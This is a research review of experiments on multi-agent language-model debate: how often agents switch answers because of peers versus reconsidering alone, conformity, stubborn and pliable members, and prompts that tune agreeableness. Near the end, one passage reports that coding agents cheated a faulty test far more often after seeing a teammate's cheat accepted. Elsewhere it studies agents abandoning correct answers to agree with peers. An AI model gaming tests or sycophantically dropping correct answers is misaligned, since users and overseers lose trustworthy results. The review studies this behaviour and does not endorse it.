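Yet the individual agents had improved, giving about 190 more correct answers on the disputed questions after debate than after reconsidering alone. An extra correct answer helps the group only if it changes the result of the vote. When a fifth agent joins four that are already right, its score goes up without changing the group's answer.

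The experiment had a single round of discussion among copies of one model, so it does not test whether a longer exchange would have broken the tie.

### Do other models behave the same way?

Hao and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro experiment with two newer models. The "switched" column gives the share of answers that stayed the same in the control but then changed to a peer's answer.

| Model | Changed without peers | Switched to a peer's answer | Beneficial | Harmful | Wrong to wrong |
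|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 29.3% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 21.9% | 40 | 39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.1% | 38.7% | 39 | 37 | 93 |

The control, in which the model reconsiders alone, matters most for Qwen3-Plus. The model changed 74.1% of its disputed answers when it reconsidered alone but only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers. Without the control, researchers would have attributed the 47.8% to peer influence, even though the model changed fewer answers when it saw its peers' answers.

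Beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, including graduate-level science questions and two other sets of reasoning problems. But most of the margins were slim, and only the main GPT-4o experiment had enough data to rule out an even split.

Harmful changes were also hard to predict. A statistical model used the agents' first answers and confidence to rank them by how likely they were to adopt a peer's answer. It scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.66 for harmful changes. Telling the agents it flagged to resist their peers reduced both good and bad changes.

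### Many changes come before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues studied when an agent changes its mind, using three-agent debates on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In their no-peer control, which they call reflection, the same agents had the same number of rounds to think but did not see their peers' messages.

The researchers took every response in which an agent changed its answer, cut it off before the agent had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer at once. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the one that the agent went on to give in full:

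| Model | Already at the new answer, debate | Already at the new answer, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were therefore in place before the agent wrote any justification. The agents may still have been responding to the arguments, since they had already read their peers' reasoning. Part of the gap is to be expected, because in a debate the new answer is usually already in the prompt, whereas an agent on its own has to work it out.

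In tests on Qwen, the researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler left the gap at 47 points, so the delay alone did not matter. Reasoning about a different question shrank the gap to 4.6 points, but mostly by raising the reflection figure to 48.0%, which is hard to interpret.

In the tests that removed part of a peer's message, seeing only the peer's answer multiplied Qwen's odds of choosing that answer over its own earlier one by about 1.8. Seeing only the reasoning, without its final line, multiplied the odds by about 3.7, and seeing the complete message multiplied them by about 7. This is almost exactly the combined effect we would expect if the answer and the reasoning influenced Qwen independently. The complete message had a larger effect than its parts suggested on Llama, and a smaller one on Gemma.

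Reasoning thus had the larger effect, though removing the last line of a worked solution often leaves the answer easy to guess. Hao and colleagues counted 960 switches after bare answers and only 487 that required reasoning. Their counts are compatible with a larger effect of reasoning because they attributed to the bare answer every switch it could produce by itself, even if the reasoning would have produced the same switch.

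Ownership mattered as well. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier response, without altering its text, the odds of choosing its answer rose by a factor of 2.1 on Qwen and 3.7 on Gemma. These models give extra weight to words that appear to be theirs, which is a form of stubbornness that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. (The team's test of how peers' credentials and past accuracy affect their influence is a separate matter.)

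### Three agents with one opinion

Debate made the groups unanimous much more often, including when they were wrong. Batra and colleagues measured the share of questions on which all three agents settled on the same wrong answer. This share was 6.6% with reflection and 9.8% with debate on Qwen, and 11.8% and 19.2% on Llama. On Gemma, it was 3.6 points higher with debate.

In most of these errors, the wrong answer was already the majority's before the debate. When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended in agreement, the group settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When that majority was wrong, all the agents gave its answer after debating in 76% of cases, with both Qwen and Llama. When agents reconsidered alone instead, they all gave that answer in 54% of cases with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

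The researchers expressed this loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, then three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. With no correlation they are worth three, at a correlation of 0.25 they are worth two, and if they are always right or wrong together they are worth one.

After twelve rounds on questions on which members initially disagreed, debating groups were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, while groups whose members reconsidered alone were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the other groups.

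Agents also lose their independence when the correct answer persuades them all, so a low number doesn't prove that debate did harm. It does mean that three agents that agree after a long debate offer little more evidence than one agent, and that another vote among them cannot catch their mistakes. Unanimity before the discussion is stronger evidence than agreement after it.

### Debate against unrelated reasoning

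In the debates above, a peer's message adds relevant content, but it also makes the prompt longer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to separate these two effects. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds under three conditions, in which the agents read their peers' reasoning, reconsidered alone, or read reasoning about different problems. The questions were grade-school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and college-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard).

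| Questions and model | Debate | Reconsidering alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

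In all six rows, debate scored lower than having agents reconsider their answers alone, and it used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents scored slightly higher reconsidering alone than debating. Both scores were more than double the 25.6% of a single agent, so that gain does not appear to come from agents reading one another's answers.

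Long additional text seems to have made Ministral less accurate on GSM-Hard, whatever the text was about. Its agents dropped 70% of their right answers in the last round of debate, but this does not look like conformity, because they also agreed with one another less than agents working alone did. Unrelated reasoning lowered the team's score by 17 points, and relevant reasoning lowered it by 28.

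Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to what they call modal sycophancy, which reached 85.5%. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it appears to count every agent whose answer matches its peers' most common one, including agents that held that answer all along. In the condition with unrelated reasoning, the rate on four-option questions was about 25%, as would be expected by chance.

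Their figures for harmful changes are more informative and much less dramatic. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers in debate and 6.2% when reconsidering alone, so nearly all of that loss would have happened without peers.

The paper also reports how often at least one agent had the right answer but the vote missed it, and interprets this gap as knowledge lost in debate. On MMLU-Hard, however, the gap was larger for all three models when the agents worked alone. For Llama, it was 41.7 points alone and 24.3 in debate. Ten agents that don't communicate spread their answers over more of the options, so at least one is more likely to be right, if only by luck. Ministral's results on GSM-Hard fit the paper's interpretation better, with a gap of 32.3 points in debate and about 19 alone.

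### Where the comparisons differ

None of the three controlled comparisons found a broad advantage for debate over reconsidering alone. Hao and colleagues found a tie, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate mostly did worse. Batra and colleagues found no clear difference with Qwen and Gemma, but an advantage for debate with Llama, whose accuracy fell when it reconsidered alone.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B conflict less than they seem to. In Batra's experiment, debate raised Llama's accuracy from 73.9% in the initial vote to 78.1% on safety questions, where the task is often to decide whether to refuse a request. On knowledge questions, which are closer to the ones Bertalanič and Fortuna used, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6%.

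How each experiment passed on the arguments probably matters too. Hao's agents read their peers' reasoning in full. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens (roughly a hundred words) and showed an agent nine of these fragments at once, so their experiment is a poor test of whether a good argument can correct a mistake.

*The Cost of Consensus* also reports exceptions. Qwen3-8B-think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after reconsidering alone. It seldom changed its answers, and in the first exchange its corrections outnumbered its new errors by more than five to one. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50% without it, but did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard. Both tests used only 100 questions, but the exceptions are reasons not to assume that the negative results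 apply to stronger models or more varied groups.

All three studies used short-answer questions that a computer could mark, and gave every agent in a group the same question and information. So they cannot show what happens when one agent has read a document or run a test that the others have not.

### Does an agent that says it agrees change its answer?

Opinion questions have no answer key to show whether a change was an improvement, but researchers can still check whether a change of tone comes with a change of position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates between two or three models on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At every turn, the agent wrote a reply, rated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its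 own choice among the survey's options.

The agents' ratings of agreement depended heavily on their instructions. Agents told to look for common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group. When they were told to test each position critically, the figure fell to between 10% and 19%. A separate model that read only the text of the replies mostly confirmed these ratings.

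The agents rarely changed their answers. In two-agent debates, they switched options in 4% to 5% of turns, and in every set-up the final choice matched the initial one more than 90% of the time. In another test, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose its partner. The partner then strongly agreed in only 6.3% of replies, down from 50.0%, but switched options only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

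These rates are not comparable with the much higher ones from GPT-4o, because Hao's analysis kept only questions on which the agents disagreed, whereas Qian's agents could start with the same opinion and argue about the reasons for it. In one example, two agents rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls and spent the debate on whether university suits everyone, so neither had a different answer to adopt.

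A change in wording can still signal a real change of position. When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it switched options every time in the all-GPT-5.6 groups and 55% of the time in the mixed groups. Each figure comes from 20 turns or fewer.

Qian also looked at the probabilities that the two open models assigned to each option. After a peer objected, the probability of the option they already held barely changed. Much of this stability comes from the model staying consistent with the text in front of it, rather than from conviction. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 46% when it saw only the question, and 93% once its own stated answer was part of the conversation. Qwen supported its earlier reasons less firmly. After an objection, it usually went from agreeing "completely" with its own previous statement to agreeing "mostly".

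A model's probabilities can also change more than its written answers. On policy questions and moral dilemmas, Batra and colleagues found that the answer they read directly from Qwen3.5-9B changed 15 to 20 points more often than the answer it wrote. These hidden answers changed even more often, by up to 19 points, when the agents had no peers, so the gap doesn't show that peers privately persuaded the model while its written answer stayed the same.

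Qian attributes the rarity of changed answers to the fact that agents with the same prompt and similar training seldom tell one another anything new. One of the few agents that really switched did so after a peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it had overlooked. Qian therefore suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree, but did not test this.

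## What do stubborn and pliable members do to a group's answer?

Stubborn members keep a group close to its first vote, while pliable members let it drift towards agreement, possibly on a wrong answer. A group gains most from discussion when members with the right answer are harder to persuade than those with a wrong one, and making everybody more stubborn or more pliable doesn't create that difference.

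### Three wrong, two right

Five agents answer a question. Three give the same wrong answer and two give the right one, so a majority vote at this point would pick the wrong answer. Suppose a stubborn agent never changes its answer, while a pliable agent adopts one of the five original answers at random, possibly its own. A pliable agent then has a two in five chance of ending up right, whatever it answered first.

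The rule is crude, but it comes close to how often GPT-4o agents in Hao and colleagues' experiment, given the same peer support, changed their answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

| Who is pliable | Average number of right answers after one round | Chance of a right vote after one round | Chance of a right vote after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Everybody | 2 | 32% | 40% |
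| Only the three wrong agents | 3.2 | 78% | 100% |
| Only the two right agents | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

If all five agents are pliable, each is right with probability 0.4 after one round, and a majority is right 32% of the time. If the two agents who start out right hold firm, only one of the other three has to switch to the right answer to make a majority. The chance that none of them does is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

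A moderate setting for the whole group does worse. If every agent rereads the answers with the same probability s and otherwise keeps its own, average gains and losses cancel, as in Choi and colleagues' model (both are 1.2s here). The average number of right answers stays at two whatever s is, and the chance of a right vote after one round never exceeds 32%. To reach 78%, the agents have to differ in how readily they change their answers, and the difference has to favour the right answer.

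Making every member pliable corrects some narrow wrong majorities, but it overturns narrow right ones equally often. A group that started with three right answers and two wrong ones would lose its right vote 32% of the time. Under this rule, making everybody pliable helps only if narrow wrong majorities are more common than narrow right ones. Real debates can do better because a sound argument may persuade more often than a flawed one. In the debates that Li and colleagues analysed, the group's answer changed from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong.

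Firmness alone is not enough either, because the wrong agents must also be willing to leave a majority. If the pliable agents always followed the larger side, the three wrong agents would see a majority for their own answer and keep it, and the two right agents would lose every vote three to two.

The agents don't know which of them are right. Giving all five the same instruction can still help, but only if it makes each agent's readiness to change its answer depend on something that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as whether a derivation passes a check.

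### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied the mix of members. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and gave each agent one of eight system prompts, ranging from independent (level 1) to servile (level 8). Agents at level 1, called "troublemakers", were instructed to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, but they were free to change their minds. Agents at level 8, called "peacemakers", were instructed to please the other agents and agree with them, even if that made their answers less accurate.

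Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, it is the share that did not end with every agent right. The name is a little misleading, because a debate also counts as collapsed if the agent with the right answer keeps it to the end but the others never adopt it. The rate measures how often disagreement failed to produce the right answer, but not how early it failed.

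For two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they tried every combination of levels:

| Pair | No instruction | Worst mix | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

In general, the worst mixes consisted mostly of very agreeable agents and had higher collapse rates. The two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, and the Qwen and Llama pair did best when both were troublemakers. The largest gap between a best and a worst mix was 5.9 points, for Qwen and Llama on the harder MMLU-Pro questions.

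These results are stronger evidence against agreeable groups than for any particular combination of instructions. The best of 81 combinations for the mixed pair beat the uninstructed pair by about one point, and choosing and scoring that combination on the same questions exaggerates the gain. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

Yao and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, so that at least one agent challenges the group and at least one can still be persuaded. Their evidence comes partly from debates between one Llama and two Qwen agents, where the best mix combined a peacemaker with troublemakers. The recommendation is plausible and, like the five-agent example, relies on having both firm and persuadable members. But a fixed role makes an agent equally agreeable whether it is right or wrong, so the mix works against the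 group when only the peacemaker has the right answer.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini rate each response from 0 to 100 for how far it echoed other agents without independent reasoning. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. Some of that correlation is built in, because GPT-5-mini was told to count changing a response to match others as a sign of echoing. The timing is more informative, with agents echoing one another least in the first round and more as the debate went on. The researchers suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

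Some of the debates had a judge, another agent that read the arguments and picked one debater's answer. Making the judge more or less agreeable barely affected accuracy, which stayed at about 86% to 87% on CommonsenseQA. This may be because a judge has to choose between debaters who disagree, so an instruction to please everyone gives it no reason to prefer either. Adding a judge to a pair of debaters did raise accuracy, from 83.6% to 86.7% with two Qwen agents and from 81.0% to 86.5% with the mixed pair. However, a judge can break a one-to-one tie, which two debaters cannot do by voting.

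### Groups of unequal models

Members can also differ without being instructed to, because some models are better at the task. Wynn and colleagues formed all ten possible groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions per task and five repetitions. Alone, the three models scored 83%, 56% and 34% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

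| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on maths. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly two points, so many of the small changes could be noise. The large losses are less likely to be, and most of them came from groups without a GPT agent.

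A majority of stronger agents did not guarantee a gain from debate. Two GPT agents could outvote one Mistral agent whenever they agreed, but the group still did slightly worse after debate on all three tasks. A group of one GPT agent and two Llama agents gained three to four points on MMLU and maths. Debate has most to offer a group like this, because two weaker agents can overrule a stronger one in a plain vote, while discussion gives them a chance to adopt its answer.

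Llama seems to have been the pliable member of the maths groups. Wynn and colleagues found that it made far more harmful changes in maths than GPT or Mistral, although Mistral was by far the weakest at the subject. Debating lowered the score of three Llama agents by 3.4 points, and replacing one of them with a Mistral agent doubled the loss. The damage therefore depended on how easily the better model gave up its answers as well as on how bad its peer's answers were.

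In many groups, accuracy fell further with each round, most clearly on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones. Agents tend to give way when no peer agrees with them, which is a particular problem in groups of unequal ability. The strongest member is the most likely to solve a question that the others miss, so it will often be alone when its answer is most valuable.

The experiment had no control in which the agents reconsidered without peers, so discussion may not have caused the whole decline. In the study by Batra and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B also lost accuracy when it reconsidered alone.

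### Who can leave a wrong majority?

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested agents on logic puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. Three agents, usually built on different models, each proposed a role for every character. They then debated and revised their answers one character at a time, settling each role by majority vote, with GPT-5 breaking ties.

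The researchers recorded where an agent stood before each exchange and whether it was right afterwards:

| Starting position | How often the agent was right afterwards |
|---|---|
| Right, in the majority | Over 97% for every model |
| Wrong, in the majority | 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team |
| Right, in the minority | More often than agents that started wrong in the minority |

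The stronger models overcame a wrong majority about a third of the time, and the weakest hardly ever did. Some of the failures probably had nothing to do with pressure, because a majority of three can be unanimous, and then no peer has the right answer.

Wu and colleagues interpret the result for minorities as a bias towards the agent's initial answer, but the teams' make-up could also explain it. In a mixed team, an agent that is alone and right is probably the strongest model, and one that is alone and wrong is probably the weakest. The strong model may keep its answer because it can verify the logic, while the weak one may keep its answer because it can't recognise a correct solution. If so, the puzzles resemble the favourable version of the five-agent example more than common-sense questions do, because strong agents have good reason to keep their answers.

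A statistical analysis estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the accuracy of the final solution. The largest positive estimate was for moves from a wrong majority to the right answer, which were relatively rare, and it grew with the size of the puzzle. Part of the reason is that when two agents are wrong and one is right, a single correction reverses the vote.

Groups that began a puzzle without a clear majority finished with about 8.5 percentage points more roles correct, after controlling for other measured factors. This fits the idea that agents reason more freely when there is no majority to join, but it is a correlation, and these groups also agreed less during the debate.

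Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the agents' arguments. Agents that acted in line with well-rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while the accuracy of those that did not was mostly below 55%. But they gave DeepSeek-R1 the solution to each puzzle, so it may have rated some arguments as sound because they led to the right answer.

Debate was much more successful here than in Wynn's experiments. The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Individual agents also improved, so GPT-5's tie-breaking cannot fully explain the gain. Agents can check answers to these puzzles line by line, which lets a correct minority argue from evidence that the majority can verify. The agents also had many turns to think, and without a control group of agents working alone, we cannot tell how much of the gain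 came from thinking longer.

### When the expert holds firm and the others don't

Teams with one well-informed member test the favourable pattern more closely. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. One member received an expert's assessment of every item, and in some runs the researchers told the whole team who that member was. The team's ranking still had an error 82% larger than the expert's own.

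Transcripts of these runs show that the shortfall was larger in teams where the expert accommodated the others (a correlation of 0.58) or the others proposed a compromise (0.55), and smaller where the others deferred to the expert (−0.44). Correlations were similar in a task about ranking election candidates, but none were statistically significant in a second survival task. How often the expert stood its ground was significantly linked to success only in the election task. An expert's stubbornness seems to achieve little if the others respond with a halfway position, which is possible in a ranking but not in a multiple-choice question.

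The teams' tendency to compromise also protected them from bad members. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results barely suffered. Deferring to any confident member who won't budge would help a team that has an expert, but it would also let a saboteur do more damage.

### Stubborn members who have no better answer

A stubborn minority may win a group over or only keep it from agreeing. In averaging theory, a single immovable member can pull a fully pliable group to its own view, right or wrong, as Abedini, Mavali and colleagues point out in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026). *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that, in populations of language-model agents, making up to 10% of the agents stubborn shifted the average opinion by at most 0.15. However, the share of runs that reached consensus fell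 from 100% to 0% with Llama, from 91.4% to 9.9% with Mistral, and from 91.4% to 70.4% with Qwen-7B.

The outcome depends on how the other agents update their beliefs. Akbar and colleagues used agents that revised their beliefs by a formula, and increased the committed share of the population from 5% to 40%. The other agents moved towards the committed ones gradually, with no tipping point.

Whether disagreement is a failure depends on the task. In a game that rewarded agents for reaching consensus, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between stubborn moves and success. ChatGPT 5.6-sol made far fewer stubborn moves than the other models and earned the highest payoff. On a question with a right answer, making few stubborn moves could lead a group to agree quickly on a wrong one, whereas lasting disagreement would at least show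 that the group's answer is uncertain.

Adding a disagreeable member to create friction has not worked well either. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave some agents instructions such as to be "very unkind, very uncooperative", and counted the milestones their teams reached. GPT-4o teams developing research ideas averaged 10.5 milestones normally and 3.5 when every member was disagreeable. With one disagreeable member, they averaged 9.7, 4.2 or 7.6, depending on that member's position in the team.

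In Keluskar and colleagues' tests of three models, two kinds of task and three positions, no team with a critic did better than the ordinary team. They still recommend a single critic in the lead position, which did less harm than a wholly disagreeable team. Hostility is also a poor proxy for firmness, since an agent can keep a well-supported answer without being hostile.

Pliable agents can pick up cheating from their peers as well as answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in either condition.

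## Can a prompt set how easily an agent gives way?

A prompt can make an agent give way more or less often, but it does not reliably produce a chosen rate. The same wording has a large effect on some models and hardly any on others. Prompts also tend to raise or lower the rates of harmful and beneficial answer changes together, which limits how much they can improve accuracy.

### "Agree with the other agents 90% of the time"

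Du and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their agents were fairly agreeable by default, perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

In *Should we be going MAD?* (2024, first posted in 2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues instructed agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo to agree with the other agents X% of the time, and varied X from 0 to 100.

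Much of the testing used Multi-Persona, a debate in which an "angel" answers the question, a "devil" responds and a judge picks an answer. The devil's standard prompt tells it that it disagrees. With that prompt the debate did worse than the angel's first answer alone, because the devil objected to right answers too. Smit and colleagues put the percentage in the devil's prompt, and also tried the instruction in two other debate systems, using 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam:

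| Debate system | Best score on the full exam set, standard prompts | Gain from tuning agreement on the 376 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Persona | 58% | about 15% |
| Society of Minds (Du and colleagues' procedure) | 64% | about 5% |
| ChatEval | 60% | hardly any |

They then ran Multi-Persona at 90% agreement on all 1,273 MedQA questions. It went from the worst of seven methods to the best, ahead of a method without debate that had scored 65%.

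Much of that gain probably comes from fixing a bad default. A devil that agrees nine times in ten usually leaves the angel's answer unchanged. The 376 questions were also a subset of MedQA, so the researchers chose the level partly on questions they later used for the test.

More agreement did not help everywhere. Accuracy rose with agreement on MedQA and on PubMedQA, another medical set, but fell with it on CIAR, a set of 50 arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A simple calculation shows why the best level can differ. Suppose a peer is right with probability p, and an agent agrees with it a share x of the time without looking at what it said. On a question with two options, the agent is then right with probability

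x × p + (1 − x) × (1 − p).

Suppose a question has two options and the peer is right 60% of the time. An agent that blindly agrees 90% of the time is then right 58% of the time, and one that agrees 10% of the time is right 42% of the time. If the peer is right 40% of the time, the two results swap. With four options, an agent that objects blindly still has to guess among the other three, so objecting is better than agreeing only if the peer is right less than a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 got about 60% of MedQA right by itself, so agreeing was more likely to give the right answer. On trick questions, a first answer might be worse than a guess.

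The CIAR result is weak evidence for this, though. Each of the 50 puzzles counts for two percentage points of accuracy, and with standard prompts, each of the seven methods had a best score between 48% and 56%, about what random guessing between two options would give.

A percentage is also an odd instruction for an agent that sees one question at a time. An agent told to agree 90% of the time can't tell which one question in ten it should object to, so it can only treat the number as a general leaning. In Multi-Persona, raising the percentage did increase first-round agreement. The level that the researchers tuned on GPT-3.5 carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B.

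### Five levels of open-mindedness

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave each agent two settings, described in words. The first was a "belief box", a list in the prompt of statements the agent is supposed to believe, each with a strength from 1 to 5. At strength 5, the prompt describes the agent as deeply committed to the belief and firm in defending it.

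The second setting was open-mindedness, also from 1 to 5. The researchers gave agents at each level a personality questionnaire, which scores open-mindedness from 0 to 100:

| Level | What the prompt asks for | Llama-3.3-70B | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismiss opposing arguments and never change | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | Be reluctant to change without a strong argument | 47 | 17 | 36 |
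| 3 | Be hesitant to change without a strong argument | 77 | 40 | 57 |
| 4 | Be willing to change when given an opposing argument | 72 | 53 | 57 |
| 5 | Accept an opposing argument and change | 71 | 56 | 53 |

The steps are uneven. Levels 2 and 3 mean nearly the same thing, and level 5 is an order to give in.

Bilgin and colleagues tested whether behaviour followed, using 46 cases about whether a professional had broken an ethical rule. Each case came with a winning and a losing argument from an earlier argumentation game. The agent started with one argument, read the other, and said whether it had changed its stance. All three models changed stance more often at higher levels, both from the losing argument to the winning one and the reverse.

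GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its stance at the two lowest levels and changed it less than the other models overall. Phi-4 rated itself less open-minded than Llama at every level, yet it changed its stance more often at levels 4 and 5. An agent's rating of its own open-mindedness is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often it changes its stance.

The researchers then put an agent at level 5 into four-round discussions. It started with the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU, or the winning side of an ethics case, at belief strength 5. Its peers all argued for the same wrong answer or for the losing side. The table shows how often it gave way:

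| Model | MMLU, 1 peer | MMLU, 3 peers | Ethics, 1 peer | Ethics, 2 peers | Ethics, 3 peers | Ethics, 4 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that group size matters, but unexpectedly, agents mostly gave way less to larger groups. On MMLU, all three models gave way less often to three peers than to one, and only Phi-4 on the ethics cases gave way clearly more to the largest group. One possible reason is that the peers were also at level 5, so the agent with the right answer may have softened the peers' opposition.

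Even at the highest setting, all three models kept more than four fifths of their correct MMLU answers. That is good for accuracy, but it means the agents mostly did not follow the instruction to "accept an opposing argument and change your stance". The prompt partly contradicted itself, since it also told the agent to defend its beliefs and gave it the strongest possible commitment to them. Every agent in these discussions started with the correct answer, so the experiment measured only resistance and can't show whether the same agents would have accepted a correction.

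### Agreeable agents at three kinds of task

Keluskar and colleagues tested agreeableness on tasks other than answering questions. Every agent in a team got the same seven adjectives, such as "very kind" or "very unkind". Teams of three wrote code, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over a price as buyer and seller. Bargaining is the most direct test of giving way, because there is no deal until one side accepts the other's offer.

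| Model | Coding milestones, ordinary → disagreeable | Research milestones, ordinary → disagreeable | Deals when disagreeable / ordinary / agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 0% / 31% / 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 1% / 37% / 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 0% / 18% / 26% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% in every condition |

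Keluskar and colleagues attribute the smaller losses in coding to the form of the output. Code has to follow a language's rules and meet the task's specification however rudely the agents spoke to one another, while a research idea depends on the conversation. This is plausible, but the coding evidence is thin. GPT-4o and DeepSeek lost 13% and 18% of their milestones, and there were too few runs to tell those losses from chance. Ratings of code quality didn't fall, but ordinary teams averaged only 1.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, so the ratings had little room to drop.

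Outside bargaining, prompting agents to be more agreeable had little effect. Among ordinary GPT-4o coding agents, 56% of the actions in their messages were accepting a teammate's contribution. The share was 58% for agents prompted to be agreeable and 7% for those prompted to be disagreeable. The researchers suggest that training has already made these models so cooperative that a prompt can't make them much more so.

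Qian found the same imbalance in newer models. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra agents reported strong agreement in 87.3% of replies when given no instruction about tone, compared with 92.3% when told to be friendly and 16.7% when told to be hostile. By default, the agents were much closer to friendly than to hostile, at least in what they said.

Two prompts for roughly the same trait can have very different effects, and how much they differ depends on the model. Keluskar and colleagues also tried a neutral version, which called the agents direct, candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus. With this version, GPT-4o closed 16% of its deals, compared with 1% under the harsh adjectives, and its research teams recovered most of their lost milestones, reaching 8.9. DeepSeek's research teams hardly recovered, reaching 6.1.

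The disagreeable agents still negotiated. GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening price in 90% of disagreeable runs, close to the 95% in ordinary ones, but almost never accepted an offer. In a control with an explicit order never to accept, they moved in 63% of runs. The disagreeable prompt affected the final decision far more than the small concessions before it.

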